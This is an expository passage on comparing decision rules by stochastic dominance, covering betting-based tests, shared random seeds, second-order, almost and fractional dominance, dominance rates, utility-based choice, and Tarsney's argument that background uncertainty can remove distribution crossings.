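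The data are the paired first and third attempts of each batter who faced Snell three times in a regular-season game from 2016 to 2025, about 850 pairs. The sceptic bet against the claim that the batters' first attempts dominate their third. At the end of the 2020 regular season, after 395 pairs, the sceptic's wealth was 17.41, just short of the 20 needed for rejection at the 5% level. It passed 100 after about 500 pairs and was 57.84 at the end of 2025. The later fall does not undo the rejection. Bets against the claim that third attempts dominate first attempts gained little.

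The result shows that batters had some advantage on their third attempt against Snell, but not that their third attempts dominate. Most of the evidence up to 2020 came from home runs. Of ten leading pitchers, only Snell and two others had a final wealth above 10, and Clayton Kershaw's was 0.26. The comparison includes only games in which the pitcher stayed in long enough to face the batter a third time. If managers tend to remove pitchers who are having a bad day, the data may understate the batters' advantage.

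Establishing dominance is as difficult with bets as with t-statistics. Arnold and colleagues prove that no single bet against non-dominance can be expected to increase the sceptic's wealth whenever dominance holds. If there are only a few possible results, the sceptic can play a separate game at each threshold and claim dominance once the wealth in every game is at least 20. If the results are continuous, the sceptic can claim dominance only over a range where the CDFs differ by at least some minimum amount.

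### Shared random seeds

Simulation studies often give both rules the same random seed in each run, so that they face the same coin tosses or the same candidates. Shared seeds don't affect whether one rule dominates, but they change how much the gap between the sample CDFs varies by chance.

At a given threshold, let p be the probability that only A's result is at or below it, and q the probability that only B's is. With n pairs of runs, the gap between the two empirical distribution functions at that threshold has variance (p + q − (p − q)²)/n. Suppose each rule has a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the runs are independent, the two results fall on opposite sides of it in half the pairs on average, and with 100 pairs the gap has a standard error of 0.071. If shared seeds reduce that share to 10%, the standard error falls to 0.032. If luck that helps one rule always hurts the other,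 the results fall on opposite sides in every pair, and the standard error rises to 0.1.

The chance of 2/(n + 1) for a one-sided plot and the critical value of 0.173 both assume independent runs, so neither applies when the rules share seeds. If seeds that help one rule tend to help the other, 0.173 is too high and the test misses real differences. If they tend to hurt the other, 0.173 is too low and the test rejects too often.

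Barrett and Donald's methods, as Lee and Whang describe them, also assume independent samples. The subsampling test of Linton and colleagues allows the rules' results to depend on each other, as long as each block keeps the two results from a seed together. A test for paired data may examine a relation other than first-order dominance, so researchers should check which one it uses. *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* (2026), for example, presents a Kolmogorov–Smirnov-type test for an order that depends on how the results are paired.

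The betting test is valid under any dependence between the two results in a pair, and it works better when they rise and fall together. Suppose A's result is uniform between 0 and 1 and B's is uniform between 0 and 2. If B's result is always twice A's, a sceptic betting against the claim that A dominates B never loses and could stake everything. If instead B is high whenever A is low, the best stake at thresholds up to 2/3 is a third of the sceptic's wealth, so the test takes longer to reject the claim.

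Shared seeds are especially useful when both results rise with the same source of luck. In the ten-bet game, a bettor who stakes 0.2 and one who stakes 0.4 both finish with more money the more heads there are. If they bet on the same tosses, sorting their results keeps each pair together, so every point on the sample QQ plot is on the true curve and any crossing on the plot is real. The crossing appears once the sample includes one run with six heads or fewer and one with seven or more, and ten shared runs have a 99% chance of including both.

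## Choosing between two rules whose distributions cross

When two rules' distributions cross, people who all prefer more to less can reasonably disagree about which rule is better, so choosing requires a further assumption. This assumption can be as weak as a deadline or as strong as a complete utility function. Comparing betting shares of 0.2 and 0.4 over ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is a good test of the methods for choosing, because the preferred share depends on the method.

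### Deadlines and targets

Someone who cares about only one threshold can compare the two CDFs there and ignore the rest. In the ten-bet game, a bettor with a target of 1 should stake 0.2, and one with a target of 2 should stake 0.4. For targets between 1.22 and 1.83, the two shares have the same chance of success. This method needs less data than the others because a test at one threshold chosen in advance compares only two proportions.

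If the threshold is uncertain, we can average each rule's probability of meeting it over the threshold's possible values. Suppose the deadline is normally 10 steps but may turn out to be 4. The random search that succeeds with probability 0.2 at each step meets the 10-step deadline 89% of the time and the 4-step deadline 59% of the time. The procedure that always takes 8 steps meets only the 10-step deadline, so it is the better choice if the 4-step deadline has a probability below about 15%.

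A threshold treats all successes as equal and all failures as equal. For a bettor with a target of 1, finishing with 1.01 is as good as finishing with 28.93, but few real targets are that strict.

### Switching between algorithms

With running times, a third option is often to use both algorithms. A user with two processors can run the random search and the 8-step procedure side by side and stop at the first answer. This takes 4.2 steps on average and never more than 8, so it dominates both, although it uses twice the computing power at each step.

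On one processor, the user can run the search for 8 steps and then start the procedure if there is still no answer. This takes 5.5 steps on average and never more than 16, while the search alone averages 5 steps but takes more than 16 in 2.8% of runs. Alternating between the two, one step at a time and starting with the search, also guarantees an answer within 16 steps, but takes 7.5 on average. Running the search first dominates alternating because the procedure produces nothing until its eighth step, so working on it early only delays the search.

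Switching at the crossing does not give the user the better curve at every moment. In the travelling-salesman example, a user who runs iterated local search until the crossing and then switches to the ant system has to wait while the ant system runs from scratch, unless it can build on the routes already found.

### Assuming risk aversion

Payoffs rarely allow such combinations, and a bettor may have no particular target. A natural next step is to assume risk aversion, which means that the utility function is concave, so each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. To compare two rules on this assumption, we add up each rule's quantiles from the bottom:

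L_A(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q_A(t) dt.

Dividing L_A(p) by p gives the average result in the worst share p of outcomes, and L_A(1) is the mean. Rule A second-order dominates rule B if L_A(p) ≥ L_B(p) whenever 0 < p ≤ 1, with strict inequality for some p. Lando and Legramanti (2023) use this form in *A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance* because L is bounded even when the results are not. For non-negative results with finite means, dominance is then equivalent to A giving at least as much expected utility as B for every non-decreasing, concave utility function.

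The test is simple when the quantiles cross once. Suppose A's quantiles are higher than B's at levels up to p\* and lower after that. The gap L_A(p) − L_B(p) starts at 0, rises until p\*, and then falls to the difference between the means at p = 1. The gap therefore never goes below zero exactly when A's mean is at least as high as B's, and A second-order dominates B only in that case. B can't second-order dominate A whatever the means are, because B's lowest quantiles are below A's.

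We can also prove the result directly from utilities. Let x\* = Q_A(p\*), and let k be the slope of a concave utility function u at x\*. Both rules' results are at most x\* at levels up to p\*, and at least x\* at higher levels. Since the slope of u is at least k below x\* and at most k above it, each unit of A's advantage at the low quantiles is worth at least k, and each unit of its disadvantage at the high quantiles costs at most k. Averaging over all levels gives

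E[u(A)] − E[u(B)] ≥ k × (mean of A − mean of B),

which is not negative if A has at least as high a mean.

Lottery A, which pays 4 or 6, pays more than lottery B, which pays 1 or 8, in the bottom half of the distribution. The accumulated gap rises to 1.5 at the median, then falls to 0.5 at the top, which is the difference between the means of 5 and 4.5. It never becomes negative, so every risk-averse person can choose A. In the die game, keeping a 4 or more second-order dominates keeping only a 6, because it gives higher scores at the low quantiles and has a higher mean, 4.25 against 3.92. Insurance that guarantees a minimum amount second-order dominates going uninsured if the expected payout is at least as large as the premium.

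The betting shares remain unranked. The share of 0.2 is ahead at the low quantiles, but its mean is 1.48, against 2.16 for the larger share. The accumulated gap in its favour peaks at 0.197 at level 0.618, reaches zero at about level 0.87, and ends at −0.679. The smaller share therefore has the higher average over the worst outcomes, up to about the worst 87%, but not over all of them. Higher orders of dominance, which further restrict utility, can't rank the shares either, because they still allow both a person who cares only about the mean and a person so cautious that almost only the worst outcome matters, and these two prefer different shares.

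Risk aversion would be enough to choose between the two shares if the coin were unfavorable. If heads came up only 40% of the time, the smaller share would have higher low quantiles and a higher mean, so it would second-order dominate the larger one. Betting nothing would second-order dominate every positive share for the same reason, whereas first-order dominance could not rule out any of them.

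If the quantiles cross more than once, the accumulated gap can have several low points. These occur where A moves from behind to ahead, and possibly at p = 1, so it is enough to check the accumulated gap at those points.

A slightly lower worst value can rule out second-order dominance even when the advantage elsewhere is much larger. In an example from Lando and Legramanti, one variable takes the values 13, 20, 40, 50 and 100 with equal probability, and the other takes 10, 23, 40, 50 and 130. The second has a mean of 50.6 against 44.6, but it doesn't second-order dominate the first because its worst value is 3 lower.

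### Tolerating a small violation

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, proposed almost dominance for cases like this. They reasoned that a tiny violation of dominance matters only to people with extreme utility functions, who are probably rare. In one of their examples, an investment pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and $0.50 otherwise, and the alternative is a sure $1. The investment does not dominate the alternative, but hardly anyone would take the dollar.

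To measure the violation, we find the area between the two quantile functions and calculate the share of it that goes against the rule we hope to choose:

ε = (area where A is behind B) / (total area between A and B).

Rule A almost dominates B if ε is at most a limit set in advance, which must be below 1/2. The areas are the same whether we compute them from quantile functions or CDFs. In the investment example, the area against the investment is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, and ε is about 5 in a billion.

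For the betting shares, the area is a sum over the possible numbers of wins. With six wins, for example, the smaller share is ahead by 1.22 − 0.98, which we multiply by the probability of six wins, 0.251, to get 0.062. The terms for zero to six wins add up to 0.197 against the larger share, and those for seven to ten wins add up to 0.876 in its favour. The total area is 1.072 after rounding, so ε is 0.197/1.072 = 0.18. If we accept violations of up to 20%, the share of 0.4 almost dominates the share of 0.2.

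Whether this is a good reason to stake 0.4 depends on which utility functions we exclude. Suppose an extra unit of wealth is always worth at least m and at most M to the bettor. Switching from the smaller share to the larger one then gains at least 0.876m in expected utility and loses at most 0.197M. The bettor is sure to prefer the larger share if M/m is at most 0.876/0.197, or about 4.4. Almost dominance therefore guarantees agreement only among bettors for whom an extra unit is never worth more than 4.4 times as much at one level of wealth as at another.

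Logarithmic utility is far outside this group. Its slope is 1/x, and final wealth ranges from 0.006 to 28.93, so an extra unit is worth about 4,800 times as much at the bottom as at the top. The smaller share has the higher expected log wealth, so a person with this utility has no reason to follow the almost-dominance ranking. The smaller share is also better for a much less extreme bettor, who values each unit above 1.5 a fifth as much as each unit below it. Some people outside the group still agree with the ranking. With square-root utility, the slope varies by a factor of 69, but the larger share has the higher expected utility.

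The ratio also depends on how we measure the result. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues point out that an increasing transformation can change the ratio, although it never affects strict dominance. If we measure log wealth instead of wealth, the area against the larger share is 0.405 out of 0.585, or 69%. The area against the smaller share is the remaining 31%, so the smaller share is now closer to dominance.

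Lizyayev (2010), in *Stochastic Dominance in Portfolio Analysis and Asset Pricing*, objects that almost dominance can recommend reckless choices. An even chance of losing $1 million or gaining $1 billion almost dominates a sure gain of $1 million, with ε = 0.002, but Lizyayev thinks most reasonable people would take the sure million. That seems right for people who don't have a million dollars to lose, but someone with logarithmic utility and as little as $1.01 million in existing wealth would take the gamble. A very small ε therefore doesn't guarantee that most people would agree with the ranking, particularly if the violation could ruin them.

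Lizyayev instead measures the violation in money, as the smallest average top-up that would make the option dominate. This top-up is $1 million for the gamble and half a cent for the investment in Leshno and Levy's example. For first-order dominance, the share of 0.4 needs a top-up of 0.197, which is the area against it. The top-up is easier to interpret than ε, but it doesn't reflect the size of the compensating gains.

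Almost dominance has the advantage that it can't rank options in a circle. Leshno and Levy's ratio corresponds to agreement among a fixed set of people, and if everyone in the set prefers A to B and B to C, they all prefer A to C. Müller and Wiesel (2026) show in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* that similar ratios based on squared differences can fail to be transitive.

Almost dominance is also less fragile than strict dominance, which an arbitrarily small change in a tail can break. Müller and Wiesel give a bound on how much the ratio of losses to gains can rise if one distribution is slightly wrong. For the betting shares, the ratio is 0.197/0.876 = 0.22. If the larger share's true quantiles differ from the calculated ones by 0.05 on average, the ratio is at most 0.28.

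This stability makes it possible to establish almost dominance from data, even when the results are continuous and a test could never establish strict dominance over the whole range. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, take as their null hypothesis that the true ε is at or above the chosen limit. Rejecting it is positive evidence of almost dominance. They estimate ε from two numbers, the difference between the sample means and the total area between the sample CDFs:

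ε = ½ × (1 − (mean of A − mean of B) / total area).

For the betting shares, ε = ½ × (1 − 0.679/1.072) = 0.18, as before. Resampling the data then gives an estimate of how much ε could vary by chance. The limit must be below 1/2 because, by the formula, the rule with the higher mean always has an ε below 1/2, so a limit of 1/2 would amount to comparing means.

Leshno and Levy also defined almost second-order stochastic dominance. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to their main theorem about it and corrects the definition. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* later introduced a variant designed to exclude extremely risk-averse utility functions, which the earlier second-order versions include.

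### Degrees between first and second order

Second-order dominance assumes that people never like risk, which excludes those who buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Fractional degrees of dominance include some of them by letting marginal utility, the value of one extra unit, rise by a limited amount as results improve. The permitted rise ranges from none under second-order dominance to unlimited under first-order dominance.

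*Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*, by Mao, Wang and Zhao, compares three ways to set the limit. Lottery A second-order dominates lottery B, and the last column gives the lowest degree at which A dominates B under each of the three.

| Version | Largest rise in marginal utility from x to a higher result y | Degree | Lottery A dominates B from degree |
|---|---|---|---|
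| Constant | a factor of 1/γ | 1 + γ | 1.67 |
| Exponential | a factor of e^((1/c − 1)(y − x)) | 1 + c | 1.92 |
| Power | a factor of (y/x)^(1/c − 1) | 1 + c | 1.72 |

In the constant version, A's shortfall of 1 in the top half (the area between 6 and 8) must be at most γ times its advantage of 1.5 in the bottom half, so γ must be at least 2/3. The ranking therefore holds for everyone whose marginal utility never rises by more than half. Dominance starts at a different degree in each of the three versions, so saying that one rule dominates another "at degree 1.8" means little unless the version is named.

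Mao and colleagues recommend choosing a version based on which changes to the results should leave a ranking unchanged. With the constant version, the ranking stays the same if you add a fixed amount to every result or convert them all to another currency. With the exponential version, it is guaranteed to stay the same only if you add a fixed amount, and with the power version, only if you convert the currency. The power version suits investment returns, which multiply wealth.

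Xie, Sun and Zou (2026), in *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion*, study the power version for lognormal wealth, which means that log wealth is normally distributed. If log wealth has mean μ and variance σ² in each period, investment A dominates B at degree 1 + ℓ when

μ_A + σ_A²/(2ℓ) ≥ μ_B + σ_B²/(2ℓ) and σ_A ≤ σ_B,

with at least one inequality strict. The number of periods makes no difference. At ℓ = 1, the first condition compares mean wealth, which gives second-order dominance. At smaller values of ℓ, the safer investment needs a larger advantage in μ, because the rule must also satisfy people who like some risk. In one of their examples, the values of μ are 3.01 and 3, and the variances are 0.10 and 0.11. The safer investment dominates from degree 1.5 upward.

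Mao and colleagues also compared 871 US mutual funds with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using monthly returns from 2014 to 2024.

| Degree and version | Funds that dominate the index | Funds the index dominates | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 871 |
| 1.5, constant | 0 | 160 | 711 |
| 1.5, exponential or power | 17 | 432 | 422 |
| 2 | 19 | 507 | 345 |

First-order dominance ranks none of the funds against the index, while dominance of degree 1.5 ranks more than half of them in its exponential and power versions. These two versions are close to second-order dominance here because monthly returns vary little. Between a 10% loss and a 10% gain, they allow marginal utility to rise by only about 22%, while the constant version allows it to double. Mao and colleagues treat each fund's 120 monthly returns as its exact distribution, so some of the rankings could be due to chance.

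A ranking may also need to combine several criteria. *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026) measures how strongly one option dominates another. As the order of stochastic dominance approaches 2, the measure gives more weight to the spread of results and less to their expected values.

Fractional degrees between 1 and 2 are stricter than second-order dominance, so they can't rank the betting shares. They relax the assumption that people are risk-averse, but the people who disagree about the shares are all risk-averse, to different extents.

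### Measuring how much of the distribution crosses

Another approach is to report how far the rules are from dominance and leave the choice to the reader. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues measure this by the share of quantile levels at which the supposedly better rule does worse. This crossing-quantile index is 0.25 for the two athletic training programmes. Unlike ε, it stays the same under any increasing transformation of the outcome scale.

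Arza and colleagues define a similar measure, the dominance rate. To calculate it when lower results are better, we take the share of A's results that fall where A has the higher CDF, subtract the share of B's results that fall where B has the higher CDF, and rescale the difference to run from 0 to 1. Both shares exclude any range where the CDFs are equal. A rate of 1 means A dominates, and a rate of 0 means B does.

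If two continuous CDFs meet only at isolated points, the dominance rate is the share of quantile levels at which A is ahead. This is because both CDFs rise by the same amount between neighbouring crossings, so the interval between those crossings contains the same share of A's results, B's results and quantile levels. The dominance rate and the crossing-quantile index then add up to 1.

Neither measure accounts for how far ahead a rule is, as comparing them with the almost-dominance ratio shows. Each row of the table indicates how close the rule with the better mean comes to dominating the other.

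| Rule with the better mean | Other rule | Levels where it is behind | Almost-dominance ratio ε | Second-order dominates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery paying 4 or 6 | Lottery paying 1 or 8 | 50% | 0.40 | yes |
| Betting share of 0.4 | Betting share of 0.2 | 62% | 0.18 | no |
| Random search, 5 steps on average | Procedure that takes 8 steps | 17% | 0.18 | no |
| New training programme | Old training programme | 25% | 0.15 | no |
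| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.0008 | no |

The larger betting share and the random search have the same ratio, but the betting share is behind at more than three times as many levels. The lottery paying 4 or 6 has the highest ratio but is the only rule that achieves second-order dominance, because its shortfall comes in the top half, where risk-averse people mind it least. In the last row, both measures are very small, and only someone who values an extra unit at least 1,200 times as much at some results as at others could prefer the rule with the lower mean.

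Arza and colleagues also propose the cumulative difference plot, which shows where each rule is ahead. It ranks the results of both rules together and shows the difference between their sample CDFs at each rank, with a confidence band. When lower results are better, the curve is above zero where A is ahead. The dominance rate is the share of the horizontal axis where A is ahead, leaving out ranges where the CDFs are equal. The chance that A beats B in independent runs is 0.5 plus the area under the curve, counting area below zero as negative.

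Their opening example is a choice between two methods for training a neural network, Adam and RMSProp. On a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the error rate varied between 2.2% and 4% depending on the random seed. They show only the estimated densities for this pair, and apply the full method to PL-EDA and PL-GS, two algorithms for finding the best order of a list of items. An earlier study had run each algorithm 20 times on one such problem and called them equal because their median scores were the same.

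With 1,000 runs of each algorithm, the plot showed that the distributions of PL-EDA and PL-GS cross. PL-EDA was better among the best 30% of results, while PL-GS was better at the median, at the 75th percentile and among the worst 2%. The dominance rate was about 0.5. Neither algorithm dominated the other, although a rank test favoured PL-GS with a p-value of 0.035, which some researchers would read as evidence of dominance. Arza and colleagues recommend PL-EDA to users who can run the algorithm several times and keep the best result, and PL-GS to those who must avoid a very bad one.

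Repeated runs can greatly change the comparison. Suppose two algorithms each have a 30% chance of reaching some score, and one is more likely to reach any better score. If the user keeps the best of ten runs, each has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, chance of reaching the first score. The algorithm that was ahead at the top 30% of quantile levels in a single run is now ahead at the top 97%.

The dominance rate can also change abruptly. Suppose lower is better, A is uniform between 0 and 1, and B is uniform between 0.1 and 1. A dominates, so its rate is 1. If we move 10% of B's probability to values between −0.5 and 0, the two CDFs coincide above 0.1 and B is ahead below 0.1, so A's rate drops to 0. Yet the chance that A beats B falls only from 55% to 49.5%, and the crossing-quantile index for A rises only from 0 to 0.1. Reports of a dominance rate should therefore also include how often the rules are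 tied.

### Committing to a utility function or a quantile

The strongest assumption is a complete utility function, which ranks any two rules with finite expected utilities. We can also value the difference between them by calculating the sure amount that a person would find as good as each rule. The table gives these amounts for the betting shares. Relative risk aversion, −xu″(x)/u′(x), measures how cautious someone is about risking a given fraction of their wealth.

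| Utility of wealth x | Relative risk aversion | Sure amount as good as staking 0.2 | Sure amount as good as staking 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1.48 | 2.16 |
| √x | 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| ln x | 1 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| −1/x | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

People with constant relative risk aversion should stake a share of 0.4 if their coefficient of risk aversion is below about 0.65, and 0.2 if it is above. A person with square-root utility loses little by choosing the wrong share, but someone with utility −1/x who staked 0.4 would give up the equivalent of 60% of their starting wealth.

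The calculation assumes that the utility function is known, but most people could not say whether their own relative risk aversion is 0.5 or 1. When one person chooses for many, as a pension manager does, using a single function also hides disagreement among them. A practical safeguard is to repeat the calculation over a range of plausible functions. If the same rule has the higher expected utility under all of them, the exact function doesn't matter. Otherwise, the table shows how much the rules differ under each function.

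A single quantile is easier to choose and explain. The smaller share is better at the 10th percentile and the median, and the larger share is better at the 90th percentile. But every quantile, like the median, ignores how good or bad the other results are. A rule that leaves 0.54 in its worst tenth of outcomes has the same 10th percentile as one that leaves nothing in its worst twentieth and 0.54 in the next twentieth.

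The average of the worst tenth, L(0.1)/0.1, distinguishes these two rules. For the betting shares, it is 0.43 with the smaller share and 0.12 with the larger. But it gives no weight to the other nine-tenths of outcomes, so a bettor who used it alone would never bet. Staking nothing leaves 1 unit for certain, and any positive share has a lower average in its worst tenth.

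## Whether background uncertainty can remove a crossing

Another response to a crossing is to accept either choice without adding further assumptions. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that an option is rationally permissible exactly when no available alternative dominates it. If there are only two options and their distributions cross, both are permissible.

Treating every undominated option as rational seems far too permissive. Suppose one option saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 and another saves 10 lives with probability 0.51. Neither dominates, because the second is slightly more likely to save anyone, so choosing the second would be rational. Expected utility theory is just as permissive if it allows any increasing utility function, since by the utility theorem some such function favors the second option.

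Tarsney replies that these comparisons leave out most of the outcome. An investor choosing a retirement fund cares about total wealth at retirement, which also depends on savings, a house and future earnings. Someone who wants the world to contain as much good as possible cares about a total that depends mostly on things they can't affect. Tarsney calls the part that doesn't depend on the choice the background payoff, and assumes that it is independent of the choice's payoff and adds to it. Two options that cross on their own may no longer cross once we add the same background uncertainty to both.

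### One gamble with different kinds of noise

Suppose a gamble loses 1 or gains 3 with equal probability, and the alternative is 0 for certain. With the alternative on the horizontal axis, the QQ plot has only two points, (0, −1) and (0, 3), on opposite sides of the line of equality.

Now add an independent background payoff Z with CDF F. The total with the gamble is x or less if the gamble loses and Z is at most x + 1, or if it wins and Z is at most x − 3. The gamble therefore weakly dominates if ½F(x + 1) + ½F(x − 3) ≤ F(x) for every x, which we can rearrange as

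F(x + 1) − F(x) ≤ F(x) − F(x − 3).

The left side is the probability that Z is above x but close enough that losing 1 would bring the total down to x or less. The right side is the probability that Z is at or below x but close enough that gaining 3 would lift the total above x. The right side covers an interval three times as long, so the inequality can fail only where the density of Z rises steeply, which for the distributions used here is in the lower tail.

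A double-exponential, or Laplace, distribution with scale b has density e^(−|x|/b)/(2b). For x ≤ 0, its CDF is ½e^(x/b). Dividing the original inequality by ½F(x) gives, for every x ≤ −1,

e^(1/b) + e^(−3/b) ≤ 2.

The inequality holds at scale b = 2, where its left side is 1.87, and fails at b = 1, where its left side is 2.77. The change occurs at b = 1.64. The inequality is easier to satisfy at thresholds above −1, so the gamble dominates at b = 2. In the lower tail, the gamble's points on the QQ plot are 0.13 above the line of equality at b = 2 and 0.33 below it at b = 1.

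Normal noise with mean 0 cannot remove the crossing, whatever its standard deviation σ. Its density at x + 1 is e^(−(2x + 1)/(2σ²)) times its density at x, and this ratio grows without limit as x falls. When x is low enough, F(x + 1) is therefore more than twice F(x), and the inequality fails.

| Noise | Standard deviation | Where the gamble is behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | worst half of outcomes |
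| Laplace, scale 1 | 1.41 | worst 39% |
| Laplace, scale 2 | 2.83 | nowhere |
| Normal | 2.83 | worst 6% |
| Normal | 10 | worst one in 1.4 billion |

Wide normal noise therefore pushes the crossing so far out that few people would care about it, but does not remove it.

Utility functions of the form −e^(−kx) show why the tail matters. Independent noise Z multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same factor, the mean of e^(−kZ), so it can't change their ranking as long as that factor is finite. Without noise, people with k above 0.61 refuse the gamble. Normal noise keeps the factor finite for every k, so these people still refuse, and the gamble can't dominate. With Laplace noise of scale b, the factor is infinite once k reaches 1/b. At scale 1, people with k between 0.61 and 1 still have finite expected utilities and still refuse. At scale 2, the factor is infinite from k =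 0.5, so everyone in this family who would have refused without noise now has an expected utility of minus infinity whichever option they choose. The gamble dominates at scale 2, but these people don't come to prefer it, because their expected utilities no longer rank the two options.

### The general theorem

Let X and Y be random payoffs with finite means. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if X has a higher mean than Y, there is a noise term Z, independent of both, such that X + Z dominates Y + Z. Otherwise, no such Z exists. Adding further independent noise to Z preserves the dominance. If X and Y have finite moments of every order, Z can have them too.

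The idea behind the proof is that noise averages the gap between the two CDFs. If Z has density f, then

F_(Y+Z)(s) − F_(X+Z)(s) = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) f(s − t) dt.

Without the factor f, the integral is the mean of X minus the mean of Y, which is positive. If f is nearly constant over the range of t where the CDFs differ, the weighted integral is also positive. This argument must hold at every s, which is difficult far out in the tails of Z, where a density such as the normal changes by a large factor over a short distance.

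Pomatto and colleagues solve this by starting with wide normal noise and occasionally adding more random terms that thicken the tails. The probability of adding any extra term can be as small as we like if the normal part is wide enough. For a gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, their noise has a standard deviation of $3,525 and is purely normal about 99% of the time. For one that wins $100 or loses $50, the standard deviation is $4,551. They compare these amounts to the risk of unemployment or changes in house prices.

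Much less noise is enough if it has the right shape. By the same calculation as before, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about $86 makes taking the first gamble dominate refusing it, and about $147 is enough for the second. In the rescue example, the option that may save 1,000 lives becomes dominant with Laplace noise of scale 2.6, which is within 8 lives of its center 95% of the time.

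The same noise distribution can also work for many choices. If all payoffs are between −$10 and $10 and the means differ by at least $1, a single noise distribution with a standard deviation of at most $3,000 can make the option with the higher mean dominant in every such pair. A noise distribution that does this for all bounded payoffs can't be bounded or normal.

Tarsney gives a sufficient condition that is easy to check for a known background. The first option dominates if the area between the CDFs in its favor, divided by the area against it, exceeds the largest factor by which the background density can change over a distance equal to the range of payoffs. For the gamble that loses 1 or gains 3, the ratio is 1.5/0.5 = 3 and the range is 4. A Laplace density with scale b changes by a factor of at most e^(4/b) over that distance, so the condition guarantees dominance for scales above 3.64,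 although a scale of 1.64 is enough.

### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

If value has no upper limit, maximizing expected value implies that, for any good we could do for certain and any probability, however small, it is better to take that chance of a large enough prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this fanaticism and describes two standard ways to avoid it. We can ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but any cutoff seems arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Or we can put an upper limit on utility, but then saving a person's life may count for less because others have already been saved.

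Suppose one option saves s lives for certain, a long shot saves an enormous number with probability p and otherwise none, and the same uncertain background is added to both. The sure option raises the chance of reaching a total of x by the probability that the background is short of x by no more than s. The long shot raises that chance by at most p, however many lives it might save. So if the background has a probability greater than p of falling in some interval of length s, the long shot can't dominate the sure option.

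Tarsney estimates that this minimum probability is roughly s divided by the interquartile range of the background, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. If the sure option saves 10 lives and the interquartile range is equivalent to a billion lives, the minimum is around one in 100 million. Below that, both the sure option and the long shot are permissible, whatever the size of the prize.

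In ordinary cases, dominance with the same background requires something very close to maximizing expected value. Suppose the background has a Laplace distribution and is within 500 lives of its center 95% of the time. An action causes one death with probability 0.5, saves two lives with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above 0.2523. If the possible benefit is 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected value is positive once p exceeds 0.00025, but dominance requires p to be above 0.0030, which is 12 times as high. Increasing the benefit further barely lowers the threshold for dominance. With a benefit of 2 million lives, the threshold for positive expected value falls to a thousandth of its previous level, while the threshold for dominance is still 0.0030.

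Tarsney applies this to efforts to prevent human extinction, which might make 10⁵² future lives possible. Suppose we can either save 100 people for certain or reduce the probability of extinction by one in a billion. If the interquartile range of the background is well above 10¹¹ lives, the second option probably dominates, which would make saving the 100 people irrational. If we can reduce the probability by only 10⁻³⁰, the expected gain is still 10²² lives, but the second option dominates only if the background is vastly wider.

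The answer therefore depends on the interquartile range of total value in the universe, which nobody knows well. Tarsney argues that it is at least about a billion lives, and perhaps much larger. Saving the 100 people is permissible if the range is a billion lives, but probably not if it is a trillion.

### Dominance as a backup

*Infinite Ethics 101* (Sempere, 2022) calls it absurd to replace expected value with dominance altogether, but considers it a good backup when expected values fail. Suppose lottery A pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end, and lottery B pays twice as much at each of these probabilities. Both have infinite expected value, so expected value can't rank them. B is clearly better because it dominates A. For every threshold above 1, B is twice as likely as A to pay at least that much.

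Even in this role, dominance cannot rank every pair of options. If A's most likely prize rises from 1 to 100, A has a better chance than B of paying at least 100, so neither dominates. Sempere would still choose B and suggests ignoring a finite number of contrary comparisons when they are all that prevents dominance.

Treating dominance as a backup to expected value keeps the usual advice in ordinary cases and gives an answer in many infinite ones. But it doesn't help with fanaticism, because a tiny probability of saving 10⁵² lives has a finite expected value. The backup would never apply, and the rule would still favor the long shot whenever its expected value is higher, however small the probability.

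Tarsney also describes a more modest conclusion that keeps expected utility. Anyone who accepts the standard axioms must avoid dominated options, so if their background uncertainty is wide enough and has the right tails, they must rank most ordinary options almost exactly by expected value, even if they are very averse to risk. On this view, dominance limits how much their attitude to risk can affect their choices, but they still use their utility function to choose between options whose distributions cross.

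### Whether real uncertainty has the right tails

Tarsney's case for heavy tails is indirect because no one can observe the tails of the distribution of total value in the universe. One argument is that thinner tails would require extreme confidence in one hypothesis over another that is nearly identical. Someone whose background uncertainty is normally distributed must believe that, far enough from the center, one total is a million times as likely as a total one unit further out, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

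Another argument for heavy tails comes from cosmology. The universe has no known upper limit on its size, and one prior proposed by cosmologists makes the probability density of a volume V proportional to V^(−5/3) for large finite universes, which falls much more slowly than any exponential. If the number of beings with good or bad lives grows with volume, and the average life could be either good or bad, total value has heavy tails in both directions. These tails are so heavy that the expected total is undefined, which is a further problem for maximizing expected value but not for dominance. The universe may also be infinite, and Tarsney concedes that extending the results to that case requires a theory of how to compare infinite worlds.

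Tarsney's third argument is that uncertainty about the right distribution is enough, because a heavy-tailed distribution given even a small probability eventually determines the tails of the mixture. This is true of the tails, but dominance also requires the background to be wide in the middle. Suppose the background is normal with standard deviation 1 with probability 0.99, and Laplace with scale 20 with probability 0.01. Someone who takes the gamble that loses 1 or gains 3 then has an 8.3% chance of a total of −2 or less, compared with 2.7% for someone who refuses. The crossing is near the middle of the distribution, where the heavy tail has little influence. If the normal part has a standard deviation of 10 instead, the same 1% is enough to make the gamble dominant.

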